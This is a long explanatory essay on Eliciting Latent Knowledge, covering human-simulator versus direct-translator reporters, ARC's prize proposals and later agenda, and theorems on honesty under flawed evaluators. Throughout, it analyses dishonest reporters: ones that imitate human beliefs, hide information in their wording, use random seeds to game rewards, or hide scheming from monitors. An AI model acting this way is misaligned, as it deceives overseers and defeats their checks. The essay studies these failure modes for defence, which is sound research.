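If gradient descent learns more cheaply than science, people could use it on their own picture of the world. This is the idea behind imitative generalization, which searches for the change to the human model that would let people make the best predictions. Call a proposed change z. It might be a long set of notes, or a neural network with captions on its parts. Trying out every z on real people would take too long, so developers train a model to imitate the predictions that a person with AI help would make after adopting it. They then look for the z that maximises

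log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z).

The first term measures how plausible people find the change. The sum measures how well someone who has adopted it predicts each recorded outcome y from the circumstances x.

Suppose the task is to identify dog breeds, and every husky in the training photographs stands on snow. "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "a husky is any dog in a picture with a white lower half" fit the photographs equally well. But people find the first description far more plausible, so it is chosen, and it still works when a husky stands on grass.

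In the vault example, z would ideally add the missing facts about computer memory without changing the concepts "diamond" and "robber". The overseer would then know what the predictor knows, using about as much computation as the predictor, and could still say where the diamond is.

However, the plausibility term does little to rule out a model with unfamiliar concepts if that model predicts better. Suppose one such model gives each recorded outcome a probability of 0.99, and the best model with familiar concepts gives it 0.98. Over 10,000 outcomes, the first model gains an advantage of about 10⁴⁴ to 1, enough to outweigh almost any implausibility. That model may have no node for "diamond", or it may have one with a different meaning, which could be worse because people might not notice.

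Given the night's log, an overseer who adopts such a model can calculate the probability of any value at any node and forecast the footage as well as the predictor does. But when she labels a case for the reporter, she can label only the footage, because she can't name anything else in the new model. This puts her in the same position as the overseer with the unlabelled file, and the reporter that survives is again one that gives the best answers it can get from a model people can understand.

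In the science round, a larger budget would have solved the problem. Here it would produce more exact values at the same unnamed nodes, or a model that forecasts footage even better, but neither would restore the word "diamond". The remaining gap is conceptual. The overseer still has her old model alongside the new one, but she lacks c, the correspondence between them. Christiano and colleagues don't regard this as a dead end, since they think people might recognise the right correspondence if they saw it, but it has to come from something other than better prediction.

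A theorem in *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) supports that last point. Two agents, Alice and Bob, agree on the probability of everything they observe but explain it with different hidden variables. Their observations come in two parts, and each agent's variable accounts for everything the parts have in common. Alice can be sure that her variable can be calculated from Bob's, whichever variable Bob uses, only if hers can be calculated from either part of the observations alone. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets this condition because any large chunk of the gas reveals it. The condition is necessary because Bob could use either part as his hidden variable, and Alice's variable could then be calculated from his only if that part reveals it.

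If the two parts are two stretches of footage from a rigged camera, neither shows whether the diamond is there, so Alice has no guarantee in the case that matters most. She might still be able to translate from the particular Bob she meets. Wentworth and Lorell think minds largely converge on the same concepts in practice. They point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples and that researchers can graft parts of one neural network onto another.

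### An agent that loses track of its goal

Ten years before the ELK report, de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, described the same difficulty inside a single agent. Suppose an agent that models the world with classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands in terms of the movement of atoms. Its designers then replace its ontology with a quantum one, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. The agent now predicts the world better, but its goal no longer refers to anything in its model. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis.

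One solution is to define the goal in terms of the agent's sensory input, which stays the same whatever physics the agent believes in. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because the agent's builders care about the world, and a sensor reading is only a proxy that the agent may try to manipulate. The vault's owners face the same problem when they choose plans by how the footage looks.

De Blanc proposed instead to use the structure of the two ontologies to calculate a translation between them. Each ontology consists of a finite set of states, with rules for how actions change the state and what the agent senses in it. A map φ takes each new state to a probability distribution over old states, and a second map goes the other way. If U gives the value of each old state, then U applied after φ gives the value of each new one. If the maps are good, translating a new state into the old ontology,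 predicting the effect of an action there, and translating the result back should give the same result as predicting it directly in the new ontology. The same should hold in the other direction and for sensor readings. De Blanc's program adjusted both maps to minimize the total mismatch.

He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can sense only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that there are five positions. In the best of ten runs, φ mapped each end to the corresponding end and split the middle position almost evenly between the two old interior ones. The agent therefore still heads for the right-hand end, as one would expect. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and said it wasn't tractable for large ontologies.

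More computing power would solve the tractability problem, but Christiano and colleagues point out a failure it wouldn't fix. Suppose that tampering makes a state X look just like an ordinary state Y. The method should map X to a situation in which the sensors merely look as they would in Y. But it scores best when it maps X to Y itself, because this reproduces human expectations exactly, and a faster computer would only find this wrong mapping more reliably. In the corridor example, suppose the new ontology allows for a headset that plays a perfect simulation of walking up and down. The old ontology has no headsets, so the closest match for the simulated right-hand end is the real one, and the agent would count its goal as achieved.

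### How the concepts might differ

The standard example of a mismatch between human and AI concepts is a difference in physics. People think in terms of solid objects and fluids while the AI thinks in terms of atoms, or people use the standard model of particle physics while the AI uses vibrating strings. Christiano and colleagues find these cases useful as simple examples but don't consider them very likely. Such cases would also be relatively easy to handle, because scientists are good at working out how a new theory's structures give rise to the old ones.

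A predictor could also reason at a higher level of abstraction than people do. It might make long-range forecasts from principles about how ideas spread through societies, without representing what any individual wants or believes. Those principles would still have implications for individuals, and the predictor should be good at forecasting what people say. But if its reasoning never uses the concept of a person's belief, it may be easier for a reporter to simulate a human's answer than to work out the true one.

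The ELK report treats messy mismatches as by far the most worrying kind. In these, the predictor's concepts are neither higher-level nor lower-level versions of human ones, and people might not recognise them as concepts at all. Its reasoning might mix beliefs about the world with rules of thumb about how to think, or draw on a tangle of correlations with no hierarchy. In 2021, researchers could recognise some of the structure inside large language models but failed to recognise much of it. Christiano and his co-authors also took seriously the possibility that these models think mostly in human concepts and that people hadn't worked out how to read them.

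Researchers still disagree about how much AI concepts differ from human ones. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that machines have concepts people lack, that people have concepts machines lack, and that even the concepts they seem to share would turn out to differ on closer inspection. It proposes inventing new words for these concepts. John Wentworth is more optimistic. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), he puts a probability of perhaps 10 to 20% on the position he attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on AI risk, who expects AI systems to use fundamentally alien concepts in the places that matter. Wentworth first describes an extreme version, in which a faithful translation of human concepts might be too long to fit inside the AI. He then calls this a simplification and says Yudkowsky actually expects only that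 the translation would be long. A long translation is hard to find and write down, but it exists, so even this pessimistic view is compatible with the reduction claim.

Some mismatches between concepts are harmless. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) study how to infer what people value from feedback that may rest on mistaken beliefs. They show that developers can model a person using features other than the person's own if a linear map carries one set to the other consistently with the person's beliefs and the model meets a condition they call completeness. The developers don't need to know the person's features. But if the mismatch is messy, there is no reason to expect a linear map.

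Some questions may also have no translation. Friedl and colleagues, whose theorem assumes shared variables, ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in one's own model of the world. If "diamond" had no counterpart in the predictor, not even a complicated function of many nodes, the predictor wouldn't know where the diamond was, and there would be nothing to elicit. The reduction claim wouldn't apply either, because it covers only what the predictor knows. The difficult case is when the counterpart exists but is scattered across the model.

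### Events that people have no word for

The main reply to the conceptual view is that people don't need most of the predictor's concepts. Suppose the predictor tracks bacteria and its overseers have never heard of them. The correspondence c turns a state full of bacteria into "Alice is ill" and discards the rest. Illness seems unpredictable to the overseers, but they can still learn whether Alice is ill, whether she is getting worse and whether she is alive. If they had no concept of illness, her coughing would look random to them, but they could still ask whether she was coughing. Christiano tentatively holds that events people can't understand cause problems only if they have consequences that people can understand. If so, an honest translator can discard whatever people have no concept of.

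This makes translation a smaller task, but the translation still has to be done. It handles concepts that the predictor has and people lack, such as bacteria. The overseer who adopted the best model had the opposite problem. The model lacked her concept "diamond", so she still needs c.

When a question uses familiar words, Christiano and colleagues want the reporter to distinguish the ordinary explanation of what people see from explanations in which someone has worked to produce the same appearance. If healthy people appear on camera, the ordinary explanation is that they are healthy and the camera works. Alternatively, the camera might be pointing at a moving picture, or the people might be lifelike automata or actors trained to look happy. The reporter only has to avoid giving the ordinary explanation when it is false.

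This standard can apply even when the human concept is a poor one. Suppose overseers think that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, while the AI knows about viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, and people can explain such a cluster only by miasma, the reporter should say that miasma was present. If a poisoner made the guests ill, the reporter should not say this, even though people would see the same pattern. The boundary is fuzzy, and Christiano and his co-authors wouldn't count a wrong answer about miasma as a failure of the method. In a clearer case, an AI that models the world only as constantly changing fields should still report that a chair is the one someone sat on a minute ago, unless somebody has swapped it for a lookalike.

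Sometimes people have to ask about earlier events to avoid ambiguity. If an AI assembles a strawberry from scratch, it may be unclear whether the result counts as a strawberry. But people can ask whether it came from a strawberry plant, whether that plant grew from the seed of another, and so on, back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual and was unambiguously a strawberry plant.

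### Harm that looks like chance

Tiny machines are a harder test than bacteria. Suppose an AI plans to build machines so small and strange that people have no concept of them. A translation of the plan into human terms would show people still in charge. It would omit the information they need, which is that the machines could overpower them at any time or are already steering what they think.

Christiano's answer rests on ARC's hope that people who stay safe and free to think can leave the harder questions until later. They will eventually learn about the machines and, if the AI has preserved their options, can then decide what to do about them. The ELK report sketches how this might work. A person uses narrow questions to judge what will happen to her over the next day and which possible future version of herself she would trust to decide the next step. That version does the same, and so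 on, until someone in the chain understands the machines. Small errors could build up, but people already run that risk whenever they make choices that shape who they become.

The machines would therefore have to disrupt people's thinking, which requires effects that can be described in human terms. For example, they might bias events in the brain that everyone takes to be random, so that people drift towards wanting to make paperclips. If half of these events should favour paperclips but 5,300 out of 10,000 do, the excess is six standard deviations, which chance would almost never produce. Someone who knows nothing about the machines can still conclude that these events aren't random and that she shouldn't trust decisions that depend on them.

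But she has to know which pattern to look for. An AI that builds the machines to promote paperclips must have some grasp of their long-term effects, so Christiano hopes to elicit that. If computers made of tiny machines do the planning instead, the AI must either simulate those computers or have a more general reason to expect the plan to work. Christiano would try to translate whichever it uses, but he is not certain that this would succeed. He also assumes that the people's own AI is otherwise as capable as any AI working against them.

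The reply is weakest when a single event causes the harm, because then there is no series of events to test. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a ten-second advertisement chosen by a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible. Five years later, a person who saw it decides to devote her life to making them. She is healthy and free, and she can give reasons for her choice. Every narrow question about her gets a reassuring and correct answer. Narrow elicitation can't distinguish noise from a clever plan that works for reasons people don't understand, and Christiano and colleagues doubt that their methods could be extended to do so.

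They suggest comparing her with the people she might have become. Before seeing any advertisement, she had no strong preference about which of a thousand she saw. If 999 would have left her uninterested in paperclips and only the one she saw converted her, she has grounds to distrust the conversion even without knowing how it happened. But this comparison requires the AI to answer questions about what would have happened if the marketer had acted differently, and it isn't clear that solving narrow elicitation would let people get those answers.

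The comparison can also give the wrong result. Suppose that people can think clearly only in ordinary air, and that most other mixtures of gases slowly drive them mad without obvious symptoms. Sanity is then the unusual outcome across all possible atmospheres, and an overseer who trusted the majority would favour madness. Christiano and his co-authors would add a presumption in favour of the conditions people are adapted to. The overseer then needs a judgment about which conditions matter, as well as a translation of what is happening.

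The reply also assumes that the predictor has some counterpart to the human concepts the reply uses, such as being in control or thinking freely. In a comment on Wentworth's post, Yudkowsky predicted that an AI's concepts would match human ones best for purely predictive matters, such as electrons. He expected a worse match for concepts to do with possible actions, and the worst for concepts that depend on a mind's own workings, among which he put human values and "easy to understand". He suggested that an AI might have no general notion of ease and instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method solves them. Another commenter replied that people use such concepts to understand themselves, and that this affects what they do, so an AI that predicts people well would probably need to represent those concepts. Even if that is right, the overseer still has to find where the AI represents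 them.

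## The view that the translator can be specified but is costly to reach

Christiano and colleagues hope that people would recognise the right correspondence if they saw it, and they illustrate this with a thought experiment. Suppose that aliens who are simulating our universe give us the code, enough computers to run it, and the renderer that turns its states into video, so that we can watch ourselves. Working out the rules in that code by ordinary science might have taken people tens of thousands of years. Now they can step the simulation forward and look for the parts of its state that correspond to familiar things. For example, someone could lift a cup at noon and search for whatever moved at noon. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the true correspondence might "click into place" once people found it, and that the whole job might take only a few years.

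The overseer who adopted the best predictive model is in a similar position. She could never have built the model herself, but she can inspect every step of it. If the comparison is sound, she could find the correspondence c given enough time, and the apparent difference in concepts would really be a need for a very large amount of computation. This is the middle view, and the ELK report is closer to it than to either of the other two.

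### Existence, recognition and reach

The middle view combines three claims: a correct translator exists, a patient team could recognise it, and training can reach it on a competitive budget. The reduction claim requires only the first two. A practical solution to ELK requires a translator that training can reach, but it might not require anyone to be able to recognise it, since training could happen to favour the correct translator even if nobody could confirm that it was correct.

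Christiano and colleagues offer only an intuition for why a translator exists. Their reasoning is that the predictor forecasts well because its variables correspond in some way to the world, and that human concepts work for the same reason. A translator could then map the predictor's variables to the world, and the world to human concepts. They admit that they can't say precisely what these functions should do, or even why they should exist. They therefore start with cases where the right translation is clear, such as the Game of Life. If they could solve those, they would move on to cases where nobody is sure what an honest reporter should say.

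They use the thought experiment to argue that people could recognize a correct correspondence, but they don't consider it sufficient. They want someone to describe how people would do this for any model of the world they might be given. Nobody would need to carry out the procedure, as long as we were convinced that a team of people, or a tree of people and AI assistants, could do so given enough time. Until someone describes such a procedure, the claim rests on a guess about what human insight can do.

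The simulated universe is also a favourable case because people know a great deal about the history of their own world, and a candidate correspondence has to fit all of it. The vault's overseers know much less about what happened during a clever theft, and what they do know may come from a faked image.

Interpretability researchers, who try to read a network's knowledge directly from its internals, face the same difficulty. If a single neuron tracks whether the diamond is in the room, they can find it by hand, although they must check that it doesn't instead track whether people think the diamond is there. If the concept is a complicated function of thousands of neurons, many interpretations will fit, and researchers need rules for choosing among them. Christiano and colleagues think that fully defining those rules would give a plausible solution to ELK.

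To reach the translator, developers need a competitive training method that prefers it to the human simulator. The ELK report doesn't find one. According to the report, finding any loss that prefers the translator at first seemed to be the hard core of the problem, but by the end there were several that worked in the simplest cases. It was then no longer clear that the problem involved a fundamental difficulty rather than a series of technical ones.

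### Finding a translator and running it

Finding a translator takes computation, and so does running it. Developers find a translator once for each predictor, but run it every time someone asks a question. In the unlabelled file, running the translator takes one comparison, of the 38th value with the 187th. But a file of two million values contains about two trillion pairs, and a blind search might try most of them before trying anything more complicated. In the Game of Life, running the translator can take more computation than finding it. The definition of a type D object involves only a handful of cells, but answering each question about one requires checking every history in the predictor's distribution.

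Training is a kind of search, and developers can steer it by adding a penalty to the loss for something other than wrong answers, a technique known as regularisation. If the direct translator and the human simulator fit the labels equally well, training favours the reporter with the smaller penalty. The developers therefore need a penalty that is smaller for the direct translator than for the human simulator.

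### Charging for size

A natural first choice is to penalize complexity, roughly the length of the shortest description of the reporter. The human simulator has to include people's whole model of the world, a method of inference and a way to extract the observations, while the translator needs only definitions of human concepts in the predictor's terms. Developers could widen this difference by training a reporter for just one kind of question, such as which places contain diamonds. The translator would then need very few definitions, but the simulator would still need most of the human model. Even one trustworthy narrow reporter would help, because developers could require a more general reporter to match its answers.

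The problem is that the translator may grow with the predictor, while the simulator's size depends only on the human model. Suppose the question is how many people are in a room. If the predictor represents rigid bodies, the definition of a person might be fairly short. It probably gets longer if the predictor represents molecules, and longer again for atoms and then fields. Christiano and colleagues concede that this example isn't realistic and that physics has a limited number of layers, but they think other mismatches could have the same effect.

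An analysis of the Game of Life shows how the lengths of the translator and the human simulator might grow. The translator has to store the pattern of cells for each object, so its length is proportional to the number of cells. The human simulator stores rules for how the objects behave, such as "moves diagonally at speed 1", and these rules lengthen more slowly as the objects get bigger. If the objects are big enough, the translator is longer, and a penalty on complexity selects the human simulator, which is the wrong reporter.

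The simulator may be even easier to learn if it can share parts with the predictor. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, a set of early notes from a week's work with Christiano that the ELK report superseded, explains why. A system that answers questions about the world in human terms already needs a model of the world and a model of how people see it. It needs very little more to connect the two models through the observations, whereas a direct mapping between them would be something extra to learn.

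The simulator's size may grow with the budget if the people it simulates are taught by AI assistants, since a bigger budget lets them learn more and gives the simulator more to describe. This would help if there were always more for people to learn. But there may be a limit to what people can come to understand, and there is no obvious limit to the length of the translator.

Christiano and colleagues also looked for a way to turn the translator's length into an advantage. Someone who already knows the human model can learn a lot about the predictor from a translator, much as they could learn a lot about a foreign language from a dictionary. The translator's parameters could therefore also help describe the predictor. The human simulator reveals almost nothing about the predictor, since it works with any predictor that produces video. Developers could use this difference to favour the translator,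 by penalising reporters that work with many different predictors.

A dishonest reporter can escape this penalty by memorising its own predictor. Before each answer, it checks one of the predictor's values at random and outputs nonsense if the value doesn't match, so it works with only that predictor. Memorising takes many parameters if the predictor is complicated to describe, but a predictor with a vast number of nodes may still have a short description. In a model based on physics, for example, every atom follows the same few laws.

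### Charging for time

Developers could penalise computation time instead. The human simulator has to work out which human stories would explain the footage, which takes a lot of inference even for a single question. The translator may be able to look up the answer. Its work also grows with the predictor, since answering almost any question about a network of ten trillion nodes might involve examining many of them. But the predictor has already done the difficult inference to make its forecast. The translator can reuse the results, while the simulator has to start again from the footage.

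Reuse helps more with the translator's running time than with its description length. It can shorten the description by at most the length of the human model, which is fixed. The time it saves is the time the simulator spends on inference in the human model, which can keep growing as computers get bigger.

Some invented numbers show when the human simulator has an advantage over the translator and when it doesn't. Suppose the simulator takes 10 million bits to describe, whatever the size of the predictor, while the translator takes 1 million bits plus one bit for every thousand nodes in the predictor. To answer a question, the translator performs one operation for every thousand nodes, and the simulator performs 50 million operations if the training cases are easy. If they are hard, the simulator performs an additional operation for every hundred nodes, because it must search longer to keep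 up with a larger predictor.

| Nodes in the predictor | Translator's size (million bits) | Simulator's size (million bits) | Translator's time (million operations) | Simulator's time, easy cases (million operations) | Simulator's time, hard cases (million operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2 | 10 | 1 | 50 | 60 |
| 20 billion | 21 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 250 |
| 100 billion | 101 | 10 | 100 | 50 | 1,050 |

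The two reporters are the same size at 9 billion nodes, and the simulator is smaller above that. With easy cases, they take the same time at 50 billion nodes, so a penalty on time selects the translator up to a higher node count than a penalty on size does, but fails beyond it. With hard cases, the translator is always more than ten times as fast, so the penalty on time selects it at any node count.

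A penalty on time needs training cases that are hard for the simulator, and Christiano and colleagues point out that such cases may be missing. There are many inference problems that nobody can solve exactly, such as reading an encrypted message without the key. But if the predictor can't read the message either, neither reporter can, and the case gives neither an advantage. Developers need cases that are hard to work out from the footage but easy for anyone who knows what happened, and people must still be able to label them correctly. The ELK report doesn't describe a reliable way to produce these cases, but Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule one out, and they found this counterexample more hopeful than any earlier one.

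Translation need only be part of the reporting strategy that uses the least computation. The reporter's designers would then have a question whose answer includes translation, and they could try to extract the translation from it. Christiano and colleagues think this would deal with the hardest part of the problem.

They also consider penalizing the reporter for the predictor's computation time as well as its own. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts up a fake screen, which later rips on camera. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed the theft. The simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed the rest of the video, because the rip changes what people will believe. If the penalty counts everything the predictor computes before the reporter answers, the translator gets a smaller penalty than the simulator.

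However, the predictor may determine what people will believe before it determines what is true. For example, a careful robber might first rig the camera to show the diamond whatever happens, and then take the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Once the camera is rigged, it's clear that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the robber will take it. A reporter that stops as soon as either fact is clear will output "safe" and skip the remaining computation. If this shortcut ever helps in training, the penalty favors it.

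There are more general reasons to doubt penalties on time. The fastest way to answer a fixed set of questions is often to memorise the answers in a table, which is useless for new questions. Developers therefore have to penalise size as well, which brings back the simulator's advantage as the predictor grows. With the invented figures for hard cases, the translator has the lower total penalty at every size if one bit of description counts for no more than nine operations. If a bit counts for 20 operations, the simulator has the lower total penalty above about 21 billion nodes. Real developers wouldn't know how many operations a bit should count for. They could count the logic gates in a circuit, which measures size and work together, but there is no particular reason to think the rate this implies is right.

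Faster programs can also generalise worse. Suppose a model learns how balls bounce in a box, and in training each ball hits only its near neighbours. A short program would check every pair of balls for collisions, while a fast one would check only those neighbours and fail once the balls mixed. More varied training data would correct this particular mistake, but developers can't vary the data in ways they haven't thought of.

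The trained model might run its own search for a way to answer. The quickest search tends to turn up methods that are easy to find, which aren't necessarily fast to run. Short programs are easy to find, so training that penalises the model's computation time could end up selecting for simple methods in that search. When the predictor is large, simplicity favours the human simulator.

### Cheaper ways to look honest

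In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) held a contest for better algorithms. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, according to ARC's *ELK prize results*. One family of proposals considers two nights with identical footage, one when the diamond is safe and one when it is secretly stolen. Only the translator gives different answers for the two nights, so the entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes.

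A human simulator can earn this reward by using the predictor's state as a random seed. Suppose a person who has seen the footage is 99.9% sure that the diamond is safe. The reporter could read three digits from somewhere in the predictor's state and answer "stolen" if they are 000 and "safe" otherwise. Over many nights, it would say "stolen" about as often as the person expects, and its answers would vary with the state, as the reward requires. But whether it says "stolen" on a given night would have nothing to do with whether there was a thief. If simulating a person takes much less computation than translating, so does this method.

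Other entrants proposed giving the reporter's answers to a second AI, which might try to guess the predictor's internal values, and rewarding the reporter according to how much the answers helped. But a reporter can hide information in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that people can't check. If nobody knows what is happening on the far side of the moon, the reporter can make up a story about it that encodes the information. Restricting the wording and demanding consistent answers makes such a code harder to construct. ARC's judges thought a code might still be possible in some cases, particularly where tampering is possible, because the observations then leave a lot undetermined. They gave prizes to the better versions because defeating them required an additional pessimistic assumption.

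Another idea was to penalise any reporter that would make it easier to predict human behaviour, on the grounds that a human simulator must contain a model of a person. This fails if the model is scrambled, because extracting it could then take more work than learning one from scratch. The scrambled simulator could still need less computation than a translator.

A more gradual approach is to train a series of predictors, each slightly more capable than the last, with a reporter for each. For a very simple predictor, translating the predictor's knowledge may be the easiest way for the reporter to answer questions. If each predictor differs only a little from the one before, updating an honest reporter should be easier than replacing it with a human simulator. Many machine learning researchers similarly hope that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest because staying honest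 takes only small changes.

ARC replies that predictors may not change so smoothly. A predictor that tracks gliders in the Game of Life might start tracking individual cells too and average the two forecasts, giving the new one only 1% of the weight at first. Even at that weight, translating the new part requires a whole new set of definitions. It may be easier to keep translating the old part and use human simulation for the new one. The reporter then becomes less honest as the new part takes over the forecasting.

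Entrants also proposed training the reporter on the judgments of a sequence of overseers, H(1), H(2) and so on, each with more time and help than the one before, until their judgments are eventually correct. This comes close to specifying the right answers by describing an amplified overseer. Developers could collect judgments only up to some H(N) and would hope that the reporter generalised to the end of the sequence. But the reporter might learn to imitate some later overseer H(M) instead. If H(M) still misses some kinds of tampering and imitating it takes less computation than running the translator, training would not push the reporter beyond imitating H(M).

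These counterexamples depend on the human simulator, or some modified version of it, being simpler and faster than the translator. They give no reason to think that the translator doesn't exist or that people couldn't recognise it. Even if the translator were simpler and faster, training wouldn't be guaranteed to produce it, since the theorem by Friedl and colleagues applies to training methods that don't distinguish between equally capable systems. There is also no agreement that a translator far larger than its predictor should count as reporting what the predictor knows.

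### From translators to explanations

In the 2021 report, Christiano put the chance that ELK can be solved in the worst case at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. By late 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had changed its approach and was searching for the "reason" that parts of a model's output are correlated, hoping it would point to the structure behind the correlations, such as a glider in the Game of Life. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024) described most of the approaches in the ELK report as alternatives ARC was no longer pursuing.

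The Alignment Research Center's current work still distinguishes between whether something exists and whether anyone can find it. *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes the work's aim, which is to estimate how a network behaves from its structure, at least as accurately as by running it on random inputs for the same amount of time. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, and testers would need about 10¹⁸ random inputs to observe one. If they knew about the three conditions, they could estimate each one's probability separately with about three million inputs in total.

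One version of ARC's conjecture is that for any network, a suitable explanation of its structure exists and is at most a constant factor longer than the network. An explanation is useful only if someone can find it, so a second version holds that for any training algorithm, an explaining algorithm can find the explanation in about the same time. If explaining a network takes as long as training it, the total time doubles, which ARC considers well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

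Because an algorithm will read these explanations, they may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. They are not translations into human concepts. ARC has therefore given up, at least for now, on having people recognise the right account of a network, and is trying to establish that an account exists and can be found with little computation. It still needs a way to judge whether an outcome is good. *Competing with sampling* acknowledges that a model could fool a less capable AI whose job is to detect catastrophes, which is close to the problem of the rigged camera, but mostly sets this aside.

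In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one ARC researcher, speaking only for himself, describes how the parts might fit together. Developers would monitor training and record each piece of structure as it forms. They would use the record to estimate how often the model would do something catastrophic, then train the model to lower that estimate.

He wants to monitor training because the finished network may be too hard to read. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn more from the code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, studying them after training would be hopeless in practice. This doesn't count against the reduction claim, because the scrambling protects only against observers with limited computation, and an overseer with the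 training data and procedure could repeat the training and watch. But it suggests that an overseer who starts with only the finished network could need an enormous amount of computation.

The part of this programme closest to ELK is mechanistic anomaly detection, which would check whether an output looks good for the usual reasons or for another, such as a rigged camera. The same researcher writes that nobody has turned this idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that ARC has mostly put it on hold while working on explaining why models perform well.

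Research on explanation has made real progress but is at an early stage. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) estimates the average output of simple networks with random weights without running them. For wide networks, its estimates are more accurate than those from sampling. However, networks with random weights haven't learned anything, so they have no knowledge to elicit. The harder task is to identify learned structure and use it to improve an estimate. *A Mike's-Eye View* says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this.

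Christiano, who has since returned to ARC as executive director, describes its programme as two bets in *Returning to ARC* (2026). The first, which he thinks very likely to hold, is that everything a network does has a good explanation. The second, which he puts at "less than 50-50", is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. These aren't odds on ELK itself, so they can't be compared directly with his 50% from 2021, but here too he is more confident that the answer exists than that anyone can find it in time.

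One reason to doubt the second bet comes from the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. Gradient descent allocates a network's limited capacity by keeping whatever improves performance, but one participant pointed out that a search for explanations has no such guide. The search must reliably explain any scheming, in which a model hides its real aims, even though the scheming contributes nothing to the performance being explained. It must also avoid using capacity on the countless other things that don't affect performance. The participant could not see what would make the search explain scheming and ignore the rest.

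## The view that the trouble lies in what training selects

Even if an overseer shares all the predictor's concepts and has as much computation as she can use, training could still leave her with a dishonest reporter, because it rewards answers, and two reporters can give the same answers for different reasons. Friedl and colleagues state this view most precisely, using definitions and proofs to formalize the ELK report's comparison of the direct translator and the human simulator.

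### Honest answers and true ones

Friedl and colleagues describe a question-answering system with a causal influence diagram, a Bayes net in which some nodes are an agent's decisions and others are its rewards. The arrows into a decision node show what the agent observes before it decides. The decision D is the agent's answer to a question about a variable Y. One diagram, M\*, describes how the world works, and another, Mᴬ, describes how the agent believes it works. Both diagrams have the same variables, which excludes ontology mismatch, and the agent is never wrong about what it observes.

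An answer is truthful if it gives the actual value of Y, and honest if it gives the value the agent considers most probable. Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference with two football referees. The first trusts his linesmen, who are right 99% of the time. When they wrongly report that a player is offside and he repeats it, he is honest but not truthful, because he lacked information. The second referee has linesmen who never make mistakes, but he thinks someone has bribed them. When they correctly report that a goal was onside, he disallows it. He is also honest but not truthful, because he had all the information he needed but a poor model of the world.

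This definition covers only the agent's best guess. A predictor that assigns a 98% probability to the diamond being gone and one that assigns 51% would both be honest in answering "gone".

Theorem 4.1 gives conditions under which the honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. The agent's observations must determine the value of Y, so that anyone with a correct model would be certain of it, and the agent must be capable enough. The proof uses an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, two of the paper's authors, which shows that an agent that does nearly as well as possible under many changes to its environment must have a nearly correct causal model of that environment. Suppose a piece of code is faulty and its text is enough to show this. A correct model gives the fault a probability of 1. Once the agent's model is accurate enough to put that probability above one half, its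 best guess is right, so developers who reward true answers also reward honest ones.

But developers can reward true answers only where they know the truth. The other two theorems concern what happens when developers rely on someone's judgment instead.

### An evaluator with a blind spot

Friedl and colleagues add a node E for the evaluator, which may be a person or any other source of grades. The agent gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the evaluator's best guess and 0 if it doesn't. An evaluation simulator answers with whatever the evaluator believes, so the human simulator is one kind. An agent is robustly capable on a set of situations if it gets the highest possible expected reward in each of them.

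According to Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent observes, it would expect the evaluator to give one verdict, but a different answer is more likely to be true.

Suppose an engineer grades an agent that judges whether code is correct. If she mislabels a random tenth of the examples, an agent that recognises a fault has an expected reward of 0.9 for reporting it and 0.1 for calling the code correct, so the best policy is to report it. Now suppose she overlooks 60% of timing errors, and the agent has no way to predict which ones she will catch. Its expected reward is 0.4 for reporting a timing error and 0.6 for calling the code correct, so the best policy is to call it correct. If she overlooked only 40% of them, reporting them would still have the higher expected reward.

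Real training doesn't reach the optimum that the theorem assumes, and this may help. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites evidence that neural networks fit simple patterns first. A model that already has a clear concept of correct code might therefore treat the engineer's scattered errors as noise. In experiments where a strong model learned from a weaker model's labels, the strong model avoided some of its teacher's errors but copied others. A model is most likely to copy errors that follow a simple rule, such as approving whatever the user says, because learning the rule improves its score on many examples at once.

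If an agent can learn the evaluator's mistakes, developers might learn them too and correct for them. Lang and Forré propose modelling what the evaluator believed when she gave her feedback. In one early experiment, people watching a video praised a simulated robot hand for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of it. Developers who knew that those people believed the hand had grasped the ball could interpret their praise as approval of grasping.

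Lang and Forré represent the value of an episode as the sum of its features, each weighted by how much the person cares about it. Her feedback is the same sum over the features she believes are present. Suppose the features are "hand near the ball" and "ball grasped", and from her camera angle she always believes that both are present or that neither is. Developers can then learn only the total of the two weights from her feedback, so they can't tell how much she would value the hand being near the ball without grasping it. If a second camera sometimes leads her to believe that the hand is near the ball but hasn't grasped it, they can work out each weight.

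This tells developers what people want. To reward the right behaviour, they must also know which features were really present, and the basic version of the method assumes that they know how to calculate this. In the vault example, developers can easily find out that people want the diamond to be safe, but they don't know whether it is.

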